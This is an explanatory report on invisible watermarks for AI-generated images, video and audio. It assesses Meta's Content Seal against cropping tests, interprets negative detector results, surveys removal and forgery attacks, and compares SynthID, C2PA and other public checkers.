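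Small departures from the assumption may be harmless. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 32 image watermarks, tested the bits read from 100,000 unmarked images. The bits were not perfectly fair or independent, but the measured results differed only slightly from the theoretical ones.

WavMark, an audio watermark, is a clear counterexample. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) describes a test on 10,000 genuine recordings in which WavMark's extractor returned far more zeros than ones. If the operator had chosen an all-zero message, unmarked recordings would have matched it much more often than fair coin flips would. The formula would then greatly underestimate the false-positive rate, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025).

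Choosing the message at random removes much of this problem, and *VideoMarkBench* (2025) derives its threshold on that basis. If the provider picks each bit of the message by a fair coin flip, each bit read from an unmarked file has a 50% chance of matching the corresponding message bit, even if the extractor always returns zeros. The formula then gives the correct average over all the messages the provider could have picked.

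But a provider may use one message for years, and that message's false-positive rate can differ from the average. In an extreme case, an extractor might return the same 256 bits for every unmarked picture. Nearly all messages would then produce no false positives, while a few would match every picture. No more than 1% of messages can have a false-positive rate at least 100 times the average, so a very unlucky choice is improbable. A provider can also test its message on a large collection of unmarked pictures before using it.

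The available evidence on Pixel Seal is favourable but limited. Kazempourradi and colleagues again used the original and three edited versions of each of their 85 unmarked images. They compared each of the 340 messages read from these with 50 unrelated messages, making 17,000 comparisons. The number of matching bits closely followed the distribution expected from fair coin flips. The highest was 158 out of 256, well below the threshold of 167 and about the most heads one would expect in any of 17,000 rounds of 256 flips.

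However, 85 images cannot directly establish a very low false-positive rate. With no false positives among them, the true rate could still be as high as 4.2%. The researchers calculate that showing a rate below one in a thousand would take 3,688 unmarked images without a false positive. By the same calculation, a rate below one in a million would take about 3.7 million. Meta has more than enough pictures for such a test but has published no false-positive rate for Content Seal. The formula also covers only accidental matches, not deliberate forgery.

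### Watermarking video

Watermarking each frame of a video separately is slow, because a one-minute clip at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 frames. Marking only some frames is faster, but the watermark may flicker, compression may remove it more easily, and the detector has to search for the marked frames. Video Seal instead copies the pattern from one frame to the next few. Souček and colleagues write that this can leave a ghostly trace of the earlier frame when something moves.

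Pixel Seal's embedder condenses a picture in several steps into a coarse description of its content, then builds the watermark up to full detail. For video, it uses temporal pooling, which takes advantage of the similarity between neighbouring frames. It averages the coarse descriptions of four neighbouring frames, runs the deepest part of the network once for the group, and copies the result to each frame. The remaining layers then adapt the pattern to each frame's details. This does not require retraining the model.

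The earlier the averaging happens, the more work it saves. In tests on 96 videos, averaging after the first condensing step made embedding 2.2 times as fast as processing every frame separately. Bit accuracy after combined edits fell only from 0.68 to 0.66. Averaging after the second step made embedding 1.7 times as fast with no loss of accuracy, and averaging after the third step did not make it faster.

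A detector can read the message by combining evidence from all the frames in a clip. Kazempourradi and colleagues averaged the extractor's outputs for each bit across all frames before deciding whether the bit was a zero or a one, which is how Pixel Seal and Video Seal are meant to work. Correct readings in other frames can then outweigh an error in one.

Video compression makes it harder to choose the right watermark strength. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested six short clips with a common compression setting and looked for at least 95% bit accuracy in each. At its default strength of 0.2, Pixel Seal missed this on one clip, with 94.9%. At 0.4 it passed on all six, but its score on VMAF, a video-quality measure with a maximum of 100, fell from 95.5 to 86.0. Video Seal's average bit accuracy fell from 100% at a strength of 0.4 to 95.4% at 1.1, partly because its extractor had not been trained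 on such a strong pattern. Six clips are too few for a firm ranking, but they show that a setting chosen for pictures may not suit video.

The researchers also found that the same compressed video could yield slightly different bits on an x86 computer and an ARM computer, because the software converted the colours differently on each. A few changed bits would rarely change the result for a file far above the threshold, but they could for a file close to it.

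In a November 2025 engineering post, Meta described how it added invisible watermarks to videos on its platforms. The company uses them to detect AI-generated videos, identify who first posted a video, and determine which camera or software made it. The post appeared eight months before Content Seal and does not establish which model Meta would use for Muse Video, but it describes problems that any large video service would face.

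One problem was that the watermark made video files larger. Video compression saves data by leaving out detail that is predictable or hard to see, but a watermark adds detail that is hard to predict. Meta's first version increased the bitrate, the amount of data per second, by about 20% for the same picture quality, so a 50 MB video would grow to about 60 MB. Meta reduced the increase by choosing which frames to mark, and reports that this also improved picture quality with little effect on bit accuracy. It did not publish the final bitrate increase or explain how it chooses the frames.

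Processing speed was another problem. Graphics processors (GPUs) usually run neural networks much faster than ordinary processors (CPUs), but the GPUs available to Meta's service could not compress video. The system had to send each frame to a GPU for marking and back to a CPU for compression, and it also spent much of its time loading the model. Running everything on CPUs initially took more than twice as long. Engineers then changed how the software sampled the video and divided work among processor cores, which brought the total time for one video within 5% of the GPU version. Meta chose CPUs because it could also process several videos at once on the same machine without slowing each one down.

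Meta also had trouble measuring how visible its watermarks were. Its first watermarked videos scored highly on VMAF and SSIM, two standard measures of picture quality, but people could see artefacts in them. Meta added a processing step to hide the artefacts. It also asked groups of people to inspect videos made with different settings, and checked that the message remained readable. It concluded that the standard scores could not replace human inspection.

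## Which edits the watermark survives, and what a negative result means

When Meta launched Muse Image, it promised that the Content Seal signal in a picture "stays intact — even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted". Three days later, Reuters published a test that contradicts this promise for cropping. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, report that the identification tool recognised all 40 Muse Image pictures before cropping, but missed 22 of them (55%) after they were cropped to about one-third to one-half of their original size.

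Meta replied that the tool was a preview. The company also told Reuters that the watermark should survive common edits but heavy cropping may destroy the signal. The launch announcement made no exception for heavy cropping.

How heavy the crops in the test were depends partly on whether Reuters measured "size" by area or side length, which Vyas and Davis do not specify. If size means area, a crop to one-half still has about 71% of the original width and height. If it means side length, the same crop has only a quarter of the original area, and a crop to one-third has a ninth.

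Crops like these are routine. Cropping a widescreen picture (16:9) to fill an upright phone screen (9:16) keeps 32% of its area, and cropping a 9:16 picture to a square keeps 56%. EBU Spotlight describes cropping as one of the most common changes people make to a picture before resharing it, so Meta's exception could cover a lot of ordinary use.

Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo who studies image forensics, had not evaluated Meta's tool, but he told Reuters that watermarks can be "highly effective" while they remain intact. He said that cropping, resizing, heavy compression or editing may weaken them, depending on the design. Meta says Content Seal survives three of those edits.

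Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher and doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, compared watermarks to other security measures that help without being watertight. She said that catching only 90% of cases would still be "a great leap from 0". Meta's tool caught 45% of the cropped pictures. It could still catch 90% of all the Meta AI pictures people checked if no more than about 18% of them were cropped like these and it recognised all the others. Meta is not known to have published the share that are cropped this way.

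### What the cropping tests can show

Forty pictures are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to measure it precisely. The 95% interval for the miss rate (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) is about 40% to 69%. The tool may also miss some originals despite its perfect score on them, because a tool that missed 5% of originals would still have about a 13% chance of recognising 40 in a row.

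A second test gave similar results. AI or Not, a company that sells a competing detector, ran 205 Meta AI pictures through Meta's tool, 103 untouched and 102 cropped. The table combines both tests, with intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Pictures | Missed by Meta's tool | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reuters, originals | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0–9% |
| Reuters, cropped | 40 | 22 | 55% | 40–69% |
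| AI or Not, originals | 103 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| AI or Not, cropped | 102 | 66 | 65% | 55–73% |
| of which landscapes and scenes | 52 | 47 | 90% | 79–96% |
| of which portraits, food and objects | 50 | 19 | 38% | 26–52% |

AI or Not has a commercial interest in a poor result for Meta, and it does not give the size of its crops. A chart in its article labels the second group "cropped and tampered", so some of those pictures may have had other edits. But its overall miss rate is close to the one Reuters found, and chance could easily explain the difference.

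The difference between subjects is much too large to be chance. The watermark may be the cause. If Content Seal, like Pixel Seal, is fainter in smooth areas such as sky, a crop of mostly sky or mist could have little signal left. AI or Not may also have cropped the landscapes more tightly. Either way, a sample's overall miss rate depends heavily on what its pictures show, and the intervals in the table don't account for that.

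AI or Not reports that its own detector recognised 100 of the 102 cropped pictures. This is weak evidence that its detector is better, because every picture in the test came from Meta AI. A program that labelled every file "AI-generated" would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would also test both detectors on genuine photographs and count how many each wrongly flagged.

Neither test reports a false-positive rate for Meta's tool either. To show with the same 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need to check at least 368 unmarked pictures without a false positive. Engadget managed only a handful of checks a day before reaching the limit, so this would take one account months.

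Other outside evidence is sparse. In August, Indicator and the human-rights organisation WITNESS ran 243 tests across 13 companies, including Meta. Seven of the companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator. Failures on a company's own images are therefore common, but this result does not show how Meta's tool performed.

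Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Content Seal after compression or resizing alone. The evidence for screenshots is a small test by Engadget, in which the tool recognised them. Meta's promise may well be accurate for these edits, but outsiders have tested only cropping on dozens of pictures.

### How Pixel Seal copes with similar edits

Meta's research shows that a watermark can survive moderate cropping. Souček and colleagues tested Pixel Seal and several other watermarks on 1,000 Meta AI pictures, each 1280 × 1280 pixels.

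The combined edit in this test crops the picture to half its area, changes its brightness, and compresses it heavily, at JPEG quality 40. The table gives the average bit accuracy of six of the watermarks; guessing would give about 0.50.

| Watermark | Message bits | After compression | After geometric edits | After the combined edit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pixel Seal | 256 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
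| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| InvisMark | 94 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Watermark Anything | 32 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| MBRS | 256 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The MBRS watermark survives compression almost perfectly but fails after geometric edits such as cropping. Compression leaves the hidden pattern in place, while cropping removes some of it and moves the rest. All the watermarks in this comparison work at a fixed picture size, so the software resizes the cropped picture before reading it. After a crop to half the area, the extractor receives the remaining pattern at about 1.4 times its normal scale, and usually off-centre.

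Several edits together can also damage the watermark more than each edit alone. Video Seal 1.0 reads 95% of bits correctly after compression and 83% after geometric edits, but only 69% after the combined edit. The tool may therefore fail to recognise a picture that someone has cropped, screenshotted and uploaded to a social network, even if it handles each of those changes separately.

InvisMark has the highest bit accuracy after the combined edit, but its message is shorter, so the same share of matching bits is weaker evidence. Souček and colleagues therefore also calculated the probability of such a match occurring by chance, which averaged around 1 in 10²² for InvisMark and 1 in 10⁵⁰ for Pixel Seal. Both are far stronger evidence than a detector needs, so what matters in practice is how many individual pictures give much weaker evidence than average.

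Because Pixel Seal's bit accuracy averages 0.91, at most about 26% of the pictures could fall below its threshold of 167 matching bits of 256, which allows one false positive in a million. That maximum assumes that every failed picture had 166 correct bits and every other picture had all 256. Reuters found that Meta's tool missed more than twice that maximum share.

Meta has not explained the difference, so any explanation is conjecture. The simplest is that Reuters used tighter crops. If "one-third to one-half" refers to side length, the cropped pictures kept 11% to 25% of their original area, compared with 50% in Pixel Seal's combined edit. Reuters may also have kept less of the detailed areas where a watermark can be strongest.

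Content Seal may also be a fainter watermark than Pixel Seal. Meta markets Muse Image on picture quality and may have accepted less robustness to reduce visible artefacts. A watermark that Meta adds during generation could have different weaknesses.

A stricter threshold is a less convincing explanation if the message is as long as Pixel Seal's, which is 256 bits. For 55% of pictures to fail with an average bit accuracy of 0.91, the detector would have to require more than about 83% of the bits to match. At that length, this would reduce false positives far below any level Meta is likely to need. Such a strict threshold would be normal for a much shorter message, though, since the usual threshold for 32 bits is 94%.

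Meta could settle much of this by publishing recognition rates for a few standard crops, such as 75%, 50% and 25% of the area, on different kinds of pictures. It could do this without revealing the watermark's design.

### What a negative result changes

How much a user can conclude from a negative result depends on how often the tool misses Meta AI pictures and how likely the picture was to come from Meta AI before the check. Suppose people check 1,000 pictures, and 100 of them come from Meta AI, all cropped like those in the Reuters test. Suppose also that the tool never gives a false positive.

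| Source of the picture | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta AI | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Anywhere else | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |

Of the 955 pictures with a negative result, 55 come from Meta AI, or 5.8%. The negative result therefore lowers the chance that a picture came from Meta AI by only about four percentage points, from 10%. The Reuters test was small, and the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 40% to 69%. Those rates give a chance of 4.3% to 7.1% after a negative result, so the conclusion does not change much.

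The general formula is

P(Meta AI | negative) = p · m / (p · m + 1 − p)

Here p is the chance, before the check, that the picture came from Meta AI, and m is the share of Meta AI pictures that the tool misses. The next table applies the formula to two values of p and three values of m.

| Kind of picture | Miss rate | If the chance was 10% before | If the chance was 50% before |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
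| Original file (AI or Not's result) | 2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Cropped (Reuters result) | 55% | 5.8% | 35.5% |
| Cropped landscape (AI or Not's result) | 90% | 9.1% | 47.5% |

A negative result is strong evidence that Muse Image did not make a picture if the file is the original, but it is almost no evidence if the picture is a cropped landscape. Users often cannot tell whether a picture has been cropped, so it makes sense to look for an earlier or fuller copy, for example with a reverse image search, and check that instead.

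Meta's FAQ, as quoted by Engadget, calls Meta AI's involvement "unlikely" after a negative result. That is true in the example with 1,000 pictures, where the chance is 5.8%. But Meta AI's involvement was already unlikely before the check, so the wording overstates how much the negative result contributes.

The FAQ's wording is less suitable for a picture that someone already has good reason to suspect. If a cropped picture had a 50% chance of being from Meta AI before the check, the chance after a negative result is still more than one in three. If it had a chance above about 65%, it still more likely than not came from Meta AI after a negative result. A fact-checker could easily be in this position, for instance when an account that regularly posts Muse Image pictures publishes another in the same style. Meta could make the FAQ more accurate by adding that a negative result means little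 if the picture may have been cropped.

A negative result is even weaker evidence about whether AI made the picture at all. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, 100 by Meta AI and 400 by other companies' generators, and the other 500 are genuine photographs. The 955 pictures that test negative then include 455 AI-generated ones (55 from Meta AI and 400 from the other generators). A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 47.6%, and anyone who took it to mean that the picture was real would be wrong almost half the time.

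Better robustness to cropping would barely help with this. Even if the tool recognised every Meta AI picture, 400 of the remaining 900 (44.4%) would still be AI-generated. The FAQ's definition still holds in this case, because it doesn't cover AI in general.

These calculations assume no false positives. A false positive rate of 1% would hardly affect the negative results, but the tool would wrongly flag nine of the 900 pictures from elsewhere, so only 45 of 54 positive results, or 83%, would be correct. At a rate of one in a million, nearly all positive results would be correct. The real rate is probably much closer to one in a million, given how developers set detection thresholds, but outsiders have not measured it.

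### Deliberate removal

Reuters and AI or Not used only everyday edits, not specialised methods for defeating the watermark. Someone who wants to hide where a picture came from can do more. Kazempourradi and colleagues likewise say that their benchmark of open watermarks measures whether a mark survives ordinary distribution, and does not establish that it is secure against a determined attacker.

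Zhao and colleagues proved that regeneration, in which software partly destroys a picture and reconstructs it, can remove invisible watermarks from its pixels. Jiang and colleagues found that small, deliberately chosen changes can prevent detection while altering a picture less visibly than JPEG compression or blurring does. A picture that looks untouched may therefore have lost its watermark.

Abud and colleagues compared a much wider range of attacks. They applied 34 removal techniques to 32 watermarks, including Pixel Seal, using 1,000 images from each of two collections. The techniques included ordinary distortions, regeneration, methods that clean hidden disturbances out of images, and methods designed specifically to erase watermarks. In total, the experiments produced more than 2.8 million processed images.

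The researchers also tested re-embedding, which means adding another watermark to a picture that already has one. They tried adding 26 different watermarks over each of the 32 in the comparison. Some watermarks that withstand standard distortions proved highly vulnerable to re-embedding, so a detector's developers might test compression, cropping and colour changes thoroughly and still miss this weakness.

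Re-embedding could also happen by accident. For example, someone might make a picture with Muse Image and then use another company's generator to change the background. That generator may add its own watermark, and both the edit and the new watermark could weaken Content Seal. Meta does not seem to have published any tests of this case, which is likely to become more common as more companies watermark their output.

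Combining the watermark with fingerprinting can recover some of these pictures. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested both methods on the same edited and attacked copies, the methods failed on different pictures, and together they identified 69% of the image copies. Meta could in principle store a fingerprint of each picture Muse Image makes and check it whenever the watermark is missing, but it is not known to do this for the public tool.

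With fingerprinting, the risk of matching the wrong picture would grow with the size of the database, so a service with millions of pictures would need an extremely low error rate for each comparison. Meta would also have to fingerprint each picture after watermarking it, because in the same study, embedding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of marked images no longer matched their unmarked originals.

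### Forged watermarks

An attacker can also try to add a company's watermark to a picture its generator didn't make. If this worked with Content Seal, someone could make a genuine photograph of a crime or a politician look as if Meta AI generated it. Forgery would damage the identification tool more than removal would, because it would make positive results less reliable, and those are the most useful thing the tool offers. Negative results are already weak evidence.

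*MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to Meta or its Meta Seal family despite its name, identifies two weaknesses that make current watermarks vulnerable to forgery. Many systems use a mark that does not depend on what the picture shows, so an attacker who learns it may be able to transfer it to another picture. Many also rely on a neural network to decide whether a mark is present, and carefully chosen changes to an unmarked picture can cause such a network to make an error.

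Pixel Seal avoids part of the first problem because it calculates a different pattern for each picture. But the message in that pattern can be the same every time, and the detector checks only the message, so it cannot verify that the message belongs to the picture. Content Seal may work similarly. Meta has kept its design private, which makes forgery harder, but secrecy offers less protection once an attacker has many marked pictures to study.

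Zhou and colleagues argue that robustness can also make forgery easier, because a detector that accepts a watermark after many kinds of damage accepts a wider range of files. Improving Content Seal's results on cropped pictures could therefore increase the risk of false attribution, unless Meta also adds a defence against forgery.

Even a trivial edit in Meta AI's Muse Image gives a genuine photograph an authentic watermark, so a positive result can mislead without anyone forging a watermark. Anyone checking whether the event in the picture happened then has to find the original photograph and compare the two.

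To prevent actual forgery, Zhou and colleagues propose tying the mark to the content with a digital signature. Their system works as follows:

1. An image-captioning model writes a short description of the picture.
2. The generator's operator signs the description with a private key that nobody else has.
3. The software turns the description and signature into a pattern like a QR code and hides it in the picture.
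4. A checker recovers the pattern and uses the operator's public key to verify the signature.

An attacker without the private key cannot sign a description of a different picture. Someone who copied an existing signature onto another picture would also copy the old description, and a checker could notice that it does not match. Checking a signature requires only the public key, so the operator would not have to keep the checking process secret.

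A forger might choose a new picture that fits the old description. The researchers tested this by trying to transfer a valid code to a similar image, but the resulting code was unreadable. The transfer also failed when they gave the attacker a substitute for the embedding network, trained on the same data. These results are encouraging, but the signature itself does not rule out such a transfer, so the defence against it depends on the attacker not having the real network.

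The main disadvantage is that the checker must recover the signature exactly. Pixel Seal's detector can tolerate 89 wrong bits out of 256, but a single wrong bit makes a digital signature invalid. The QR-style code can correct some errors before the signature check, and MetaSeal recovered every code from unedited pictures. After JPEG compression, its results remained stable only at quality settings above 84, while Pixel Seal still averaged 91% correct bits at quality 40, even with a crop and a brightness change. MetaSeal was also sensitive to slight blurring and to brightness increases of more than 10%.

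The description's level of detail is another compromise. A vague description, such as "a dog on a beach", could fit many pictures, so it would be easier to reuse. A detailed one is harder to reuse but needs a denser code, which Zhou and colleagues found less resistant to ordinary edits. The hidden code also changes the picture more than a short message does. Marked photographs of 512 × 512 pixels had an average PSNR of about 34 decibels, compared with about 40 for RivaGAN, an older watermark with a 32-bit message.

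The published version of MetaSeal would therefore be a poor replacement for Content Seal on social networks, where pictures are often compressed and resized. Meta could instead embed two watermarks, a robust one for finding its pictures and a signed one for confirming them. A picture with both would be much harder to forge. If only the robust watermark remained, the tool could report that the picture probably came from Meta AI but might be a forgery. Both watermarks would have to fit into the same picture without becoming visible or interfering with each other, which could be difficult because some watermarks are vulnerable to re-embedding.

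## Checking media made with other companies' generators

Meta's tool looks only for Content Seal, so a picture from ChatGPT or Google's Gemini normally gives the same negative result as a photograph from a camera. Watermark detectors usually work this way because an extractor is trained to detect only the patterns that its own embedder adds. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, as a signal that "a matching detector" can recover.

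If someone gave Pixel Seal's extractor a picture marked with SynthID, about 128 of the 256 bits it returned would match the expected message by chance, well below the threshold of 167.

Companies that use the same watermark may still be unable to read each other's marks. OpenAI has adopted SynthID, but *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Gemini detects only marks from Google's tools and OpenAI's website detects only marks from OpenAI's tools. The two companies probably use different keys or messages, and each decoder checks only for its own.

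Pictures made with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to check. The person running the model can often switch off the step that adds a watermark, leaving no watermark for any company's decoder to find.

### The public checkers in late 2026

The table compares Meta's tool with the main alternatives as of early December 2026.

| Checker | What it looks for | Whose output it covers | File types | Access |
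|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's identification tool | Content Seal | Meta AI | Images, video, audio | Public web page with a daily limit |
| Gemini, Chrome and Google Search | SynthID; Gemini also reads C2PA | Google for SynthID; anyone who signs files for C2PA | Images, video, audio | Gemini requires users to sign in |
| SynthID Detector | SynthID | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao; Apple planned | Images, video, audio | Web page; needs a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
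| OpenAI's verification tool | SynthID and C2PA | OpenAI | Images, audio, PDFs | Public web page and programming interface |
| TikTok's detector | TikTok's own watermark and C2PA | ByteDance tools, including TikTok and CapCut | Images, video | Public preview page |
| Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector | Statistical traces | Any generator, in principle | Video | Public demonstration; full version for approved organisations |

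Google's watermark, SynthID, is the most widely used of these. By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026). People had used the SynthID check in Gemini 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 marked images and videos. Users of Chrome and Google's visual search features, such as Lens and Circle to Search, can also ask whether AI made an image. The SynthID check in Gemini covers only Google's own models, according to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

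SynthID Detector, a separate website, covers more companies. When Google introduced it to a group of testers in 2025, it worked mainly on Google's output. *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess, 2025) called this the main catch. Google opened the site to everyone on 7 October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* now lists OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao as partners whose marks the site can read, with Apple to follow. In May, Google had also said that ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, was adopting SynthID. The detector's list omits ElevenLabs, but it may be incomplete, since Google introduces it with "including".

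SynthID Detector can also highlight the parts of an image or video that contain the watermark. If it highlights only the background of an edited photograph, the user has reason to think that the people in front came from the original. Meta's detector gives the same positive result for wholly generated and lightly edited pictures.

Simons asked Google whether people could check files on the site without logging in or with another kind of account, and a representative repeated that they need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. EBU Spotlight says that strong filters, heavy compression and substantial edits can make SynthID hard to detect, and that people have published tools that they claim remove it.

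OpenAI's verification tool began in May 2026 as a preview for images. It began checking audio in July and now also accepts PDFs. It covers files from ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI says it does not mark output from some older models that it plans to withdraw, and that coverage varies when customers use its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The tool does not check video, and OpenAI has discontinued Sora, its video generator. For audio, clips of 10 to 60 seconds work best.

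OpenAI words its results more carefully than Meta does. OpenAI says a positive result means that one of its tools likely processed the file, but does not show how much of the content the tool made. After a negative result, OpenAI draws no conclusion about whether its tools were involved. It notes that its check can miss files that were, for example, cropped, compressed, stripped of metadata or made before OpenAI added the signals. Meta calls its own involvement "unlikely" after a negative result, although its tool can miss files for similar reasons.

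Developers can also build OpenAI's check into their own software for free. Usage is limited, but newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers can apply for higher limits. Meta does not seem to offer a comparable arrangement, though one would help a fact-checker who reaches the daily limit on Meta's web page.

TikTok introduced its detector without much publicity in summer 2026. EBU Spotlight reports that it recognises images and videos generated or edited with tools from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, including TikTok itself, the video editor CapCut, Dreamina, Hypic and Pippit. The detector accepts images of up to 20 MB and videos of up to 100 MB. TikTok warns that it can miss files that have lost their metadata, have a damaged watermark or predate both signals. The detector is still a preview, and EBU Spotlight gives no figures for its accuracy.

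The number of separate checkers is still growing. On 2 December 2026, the French AI company Mistral announced a watermark, C2PA metadata and a public verification page for its own output. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* explains that marking is on by default in its assistant, Vibe, but developers who use Mistral's programming interface have to turn it on. Some of Mistral's output will therefore have no mark.

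### How C2PA works, and where Meta stands

Several of these checkers also read C2PA Content Credentials, the signed metadata that can travel with a file. Unlike a watermark, Content Credentials do not require a separate secret decoder for each company. Any program that follows the standard can read them and check who signed them:

1. The generator writes statements about the file, such as which program made it, when, and whether the program used AI.
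2. It calculates a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content even slightly, and adds it to the statements.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with the company's private key and attaches the result, called a manifest, to the file. A certificate in the manifest identifies the company.
4. A checker recalculates the hash, verifies the signature with the company's public key, and looks up whether it trusts the issuer of the certificate.

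An editing program that supports the standard can add a new manifest and keep the earlier one as part of the file's history. If someone edits the picture with a program that doesn't support the standard but leaves the manifest in place, the hash no longer matches and the checker reports a problem. If someone removes the manifest, the file shows no sign that it ever had one.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company puts both Content Credentials and SynthID in its images because people often remove the Content Credentials manifest by accident. OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images in 2024 but announced SynthID only in May 2026, so a screenshot of an older OpenAI picture probably has neither signal.

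The two signals can also contradict each other, because checking a signature and reading a watermark are independent procedures. For example, someone could remove the manifest from an AI-generated picture, open the picture in an editing program and save it with a new manifest that records only a colour change. The new signature is valid and the statement about the colour change is true, but the watermark still shows that AI made the picture. A user who checked only the credentials could mistake it for an edited photograph, while a checker that read both signals could warn of the conflict.

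Content Credentials can also support a claim that a photograph is genuine, which a negative watermark result cannot do. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs pictures as it takes them, and in May 2026 Google announced that Meta would begin labelling such camera-made media on Instagram.

Meta joined the C2PA steering committee in September 2024, when its members already included Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024), Meta's vice president of policy, Rob Sherman, said that C2PA had helped inform how Meta labels AI images on its platforms. TikTok joined the committee in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026), and TikTok's public detector reads Content Credentials.

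At launch, Meta's detector did not check media made with other companies' generators. Engadget reported in July 2026 that Content Seal was not compatible with SynthID or C2PA. SynthID and Content Seal are both watermarks, and neither decoder can read the other's signal. C2PA's Content Credentials are metadata, so a picture could carry them and Content Seal without conflict, and Meta's tool could check for both. Engadget does not report whether Muse Image attaches Content Credentials to its files.

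Meta's earlier image generator, Imagine with Meta AI, used metadata that other companies could read. In February 2024, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, examined one of its pictures and found a standard metadata field that identified it as AI-generated. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that combining such metadata with invisible watermarks made the markers more robust and helped other platforms identify the images. A private watermark with no readable metadata would not help other platforms in this way.

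There is no sign that the incompatibility had ended by early December. In September, EBU Spotlight wrote that Meta was not using SynthID, and Meta is not on Google's list of current and planned partners. Meta also does not seem to have announced that its public tool reads Content Credentials.

### Whether Meta should have adopted SynthID

The Verge argued that Meta should have used Google's SynthID instead of building its own system, Content Seal. It pointed to more established solutions and said Content Seal sounded like "a less accessible and reliable version of SynthID".

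The argument about access is easy to accept because SynthID checks were already available in Gemini and Google Search when Meta launched a separate web page with a low daily limit. There is less evidence on reliability. Meta's tool missed 55% of the cropped pictures in the Reuters test, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of SynthID and Content Seal on the same crops.

A shared watermark would mainly save people from guessing which company's tool to try. Suppose 1,000 pictures consist of 500 genuine photographs, 100 pictures from Meta AI, 250 from companies that SynthID Detector covers, and 150 AI pictures with no mark. Suppose also that each detector flags every picture it covers and no others.

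| Tools used | Negative results | AI pictures among them | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta's tool only | 900 | 400 | 44% |
| SynthID Detector only | 750 | 250 | 33% |
| Both | 650 | 150 | 23% |

If Meta marked its pictures with SynthID and Google's site could read those marks, people could check a picture with one upload instead of two. This would help because many people will try only one tool. The combined check would recognise no more pictures than the two tools do together, so the 150 unmarked pictures would still go unrecognised.

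This benefit was also smaller when Meta made its choice. In July 2026, the public could check for SynthID only through tools that each covered one company's output, such as Gemini and OpenAI's website. If Meta had adopted SynthID then, most users would have had one more separate check until Google opened its wider detector three months later.

Meta does not seem to have said publicly why it chose a separate watermark, so the reasons below are inferences. Other companies have given some of them for their own choices.

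One is control over who can read the watermark. TikTok (2025) described its invisible watermark as one "that only we can read", which would make it harder for others to remove. An attacker without a decoder cannot easily tell whether they have removed the mark. They can find out with a public checker, so the advantage shrank when TikTok opened its detector in 2026. Meta's tool has the same weakness, although its daily limit slows repeated attempts.

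Control over the design is a stronger reason. OpenAI uses SynthID for images and audio but developed its own watermark for text, textGrain, saying it wanted more control than SynthID offered over how to balance detectability against variety in the model's answers. Meta has to make a similar tradeoff between robustness and picture quality, and having its own watermark lets it choose the balance.

Meta also already had much of the technology, including its open-source watermarks and a working system for marking videos. That system helps identify who first posted a video, which a watermark shared with other companies might not do as well. Replacing this technology with a competitor's would have had drawbacks. Rivalry alone is a weak explanation, however, since OpenAI competes with Google just as directly and still adopted SynthID.

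Separate watermarks also avoid a single point of failure, since a reliable way to erase or forge SynthID could affect every company that uses it. Different keys would limit some of the damage but might not help against a method that exploits the shared design. But some attacks, such as regeneration, work against many invisible watermarks, so a separate design would not protect Meta from them. A widely used watermark also attracts more testing, which can reveal weaknesses earlier.

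None of these reasons requires people to visit a different website for each company. Companies could keep their own watermarks and let one public page send each file to all their decoders. If four decoders each had a false-positive rate of one in a million, the combined rate would still be at most four in a million. The companies would have to trust the page's operator with access to their decoders, and users would have to accept that several companies might process their files.

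OpenAI keeps its own verification tool, but Google's site can also read OpenAI's marks. In May, OpenAI said it aimed to support verification across platforms in the coming months. Meta could similarly give Google or an independent organisation access to Content Seal's decoder, without changing how Muse Image marks pictures. That seems a better answer to The Verge's complaint than replacing Content Seal, because it would give users most of the benefit of a shared watermark and leave Meta in control of Content Seal's design. It would be simpler still for Meta's own tool to read Content Credentials, since the standard is open and Meta helps to oversee it.

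### Classifiers for media without marks

Shared or not, a watermark cannot help with the 150 unmarked pictures in the example. For those, a checker has to use a classifier.

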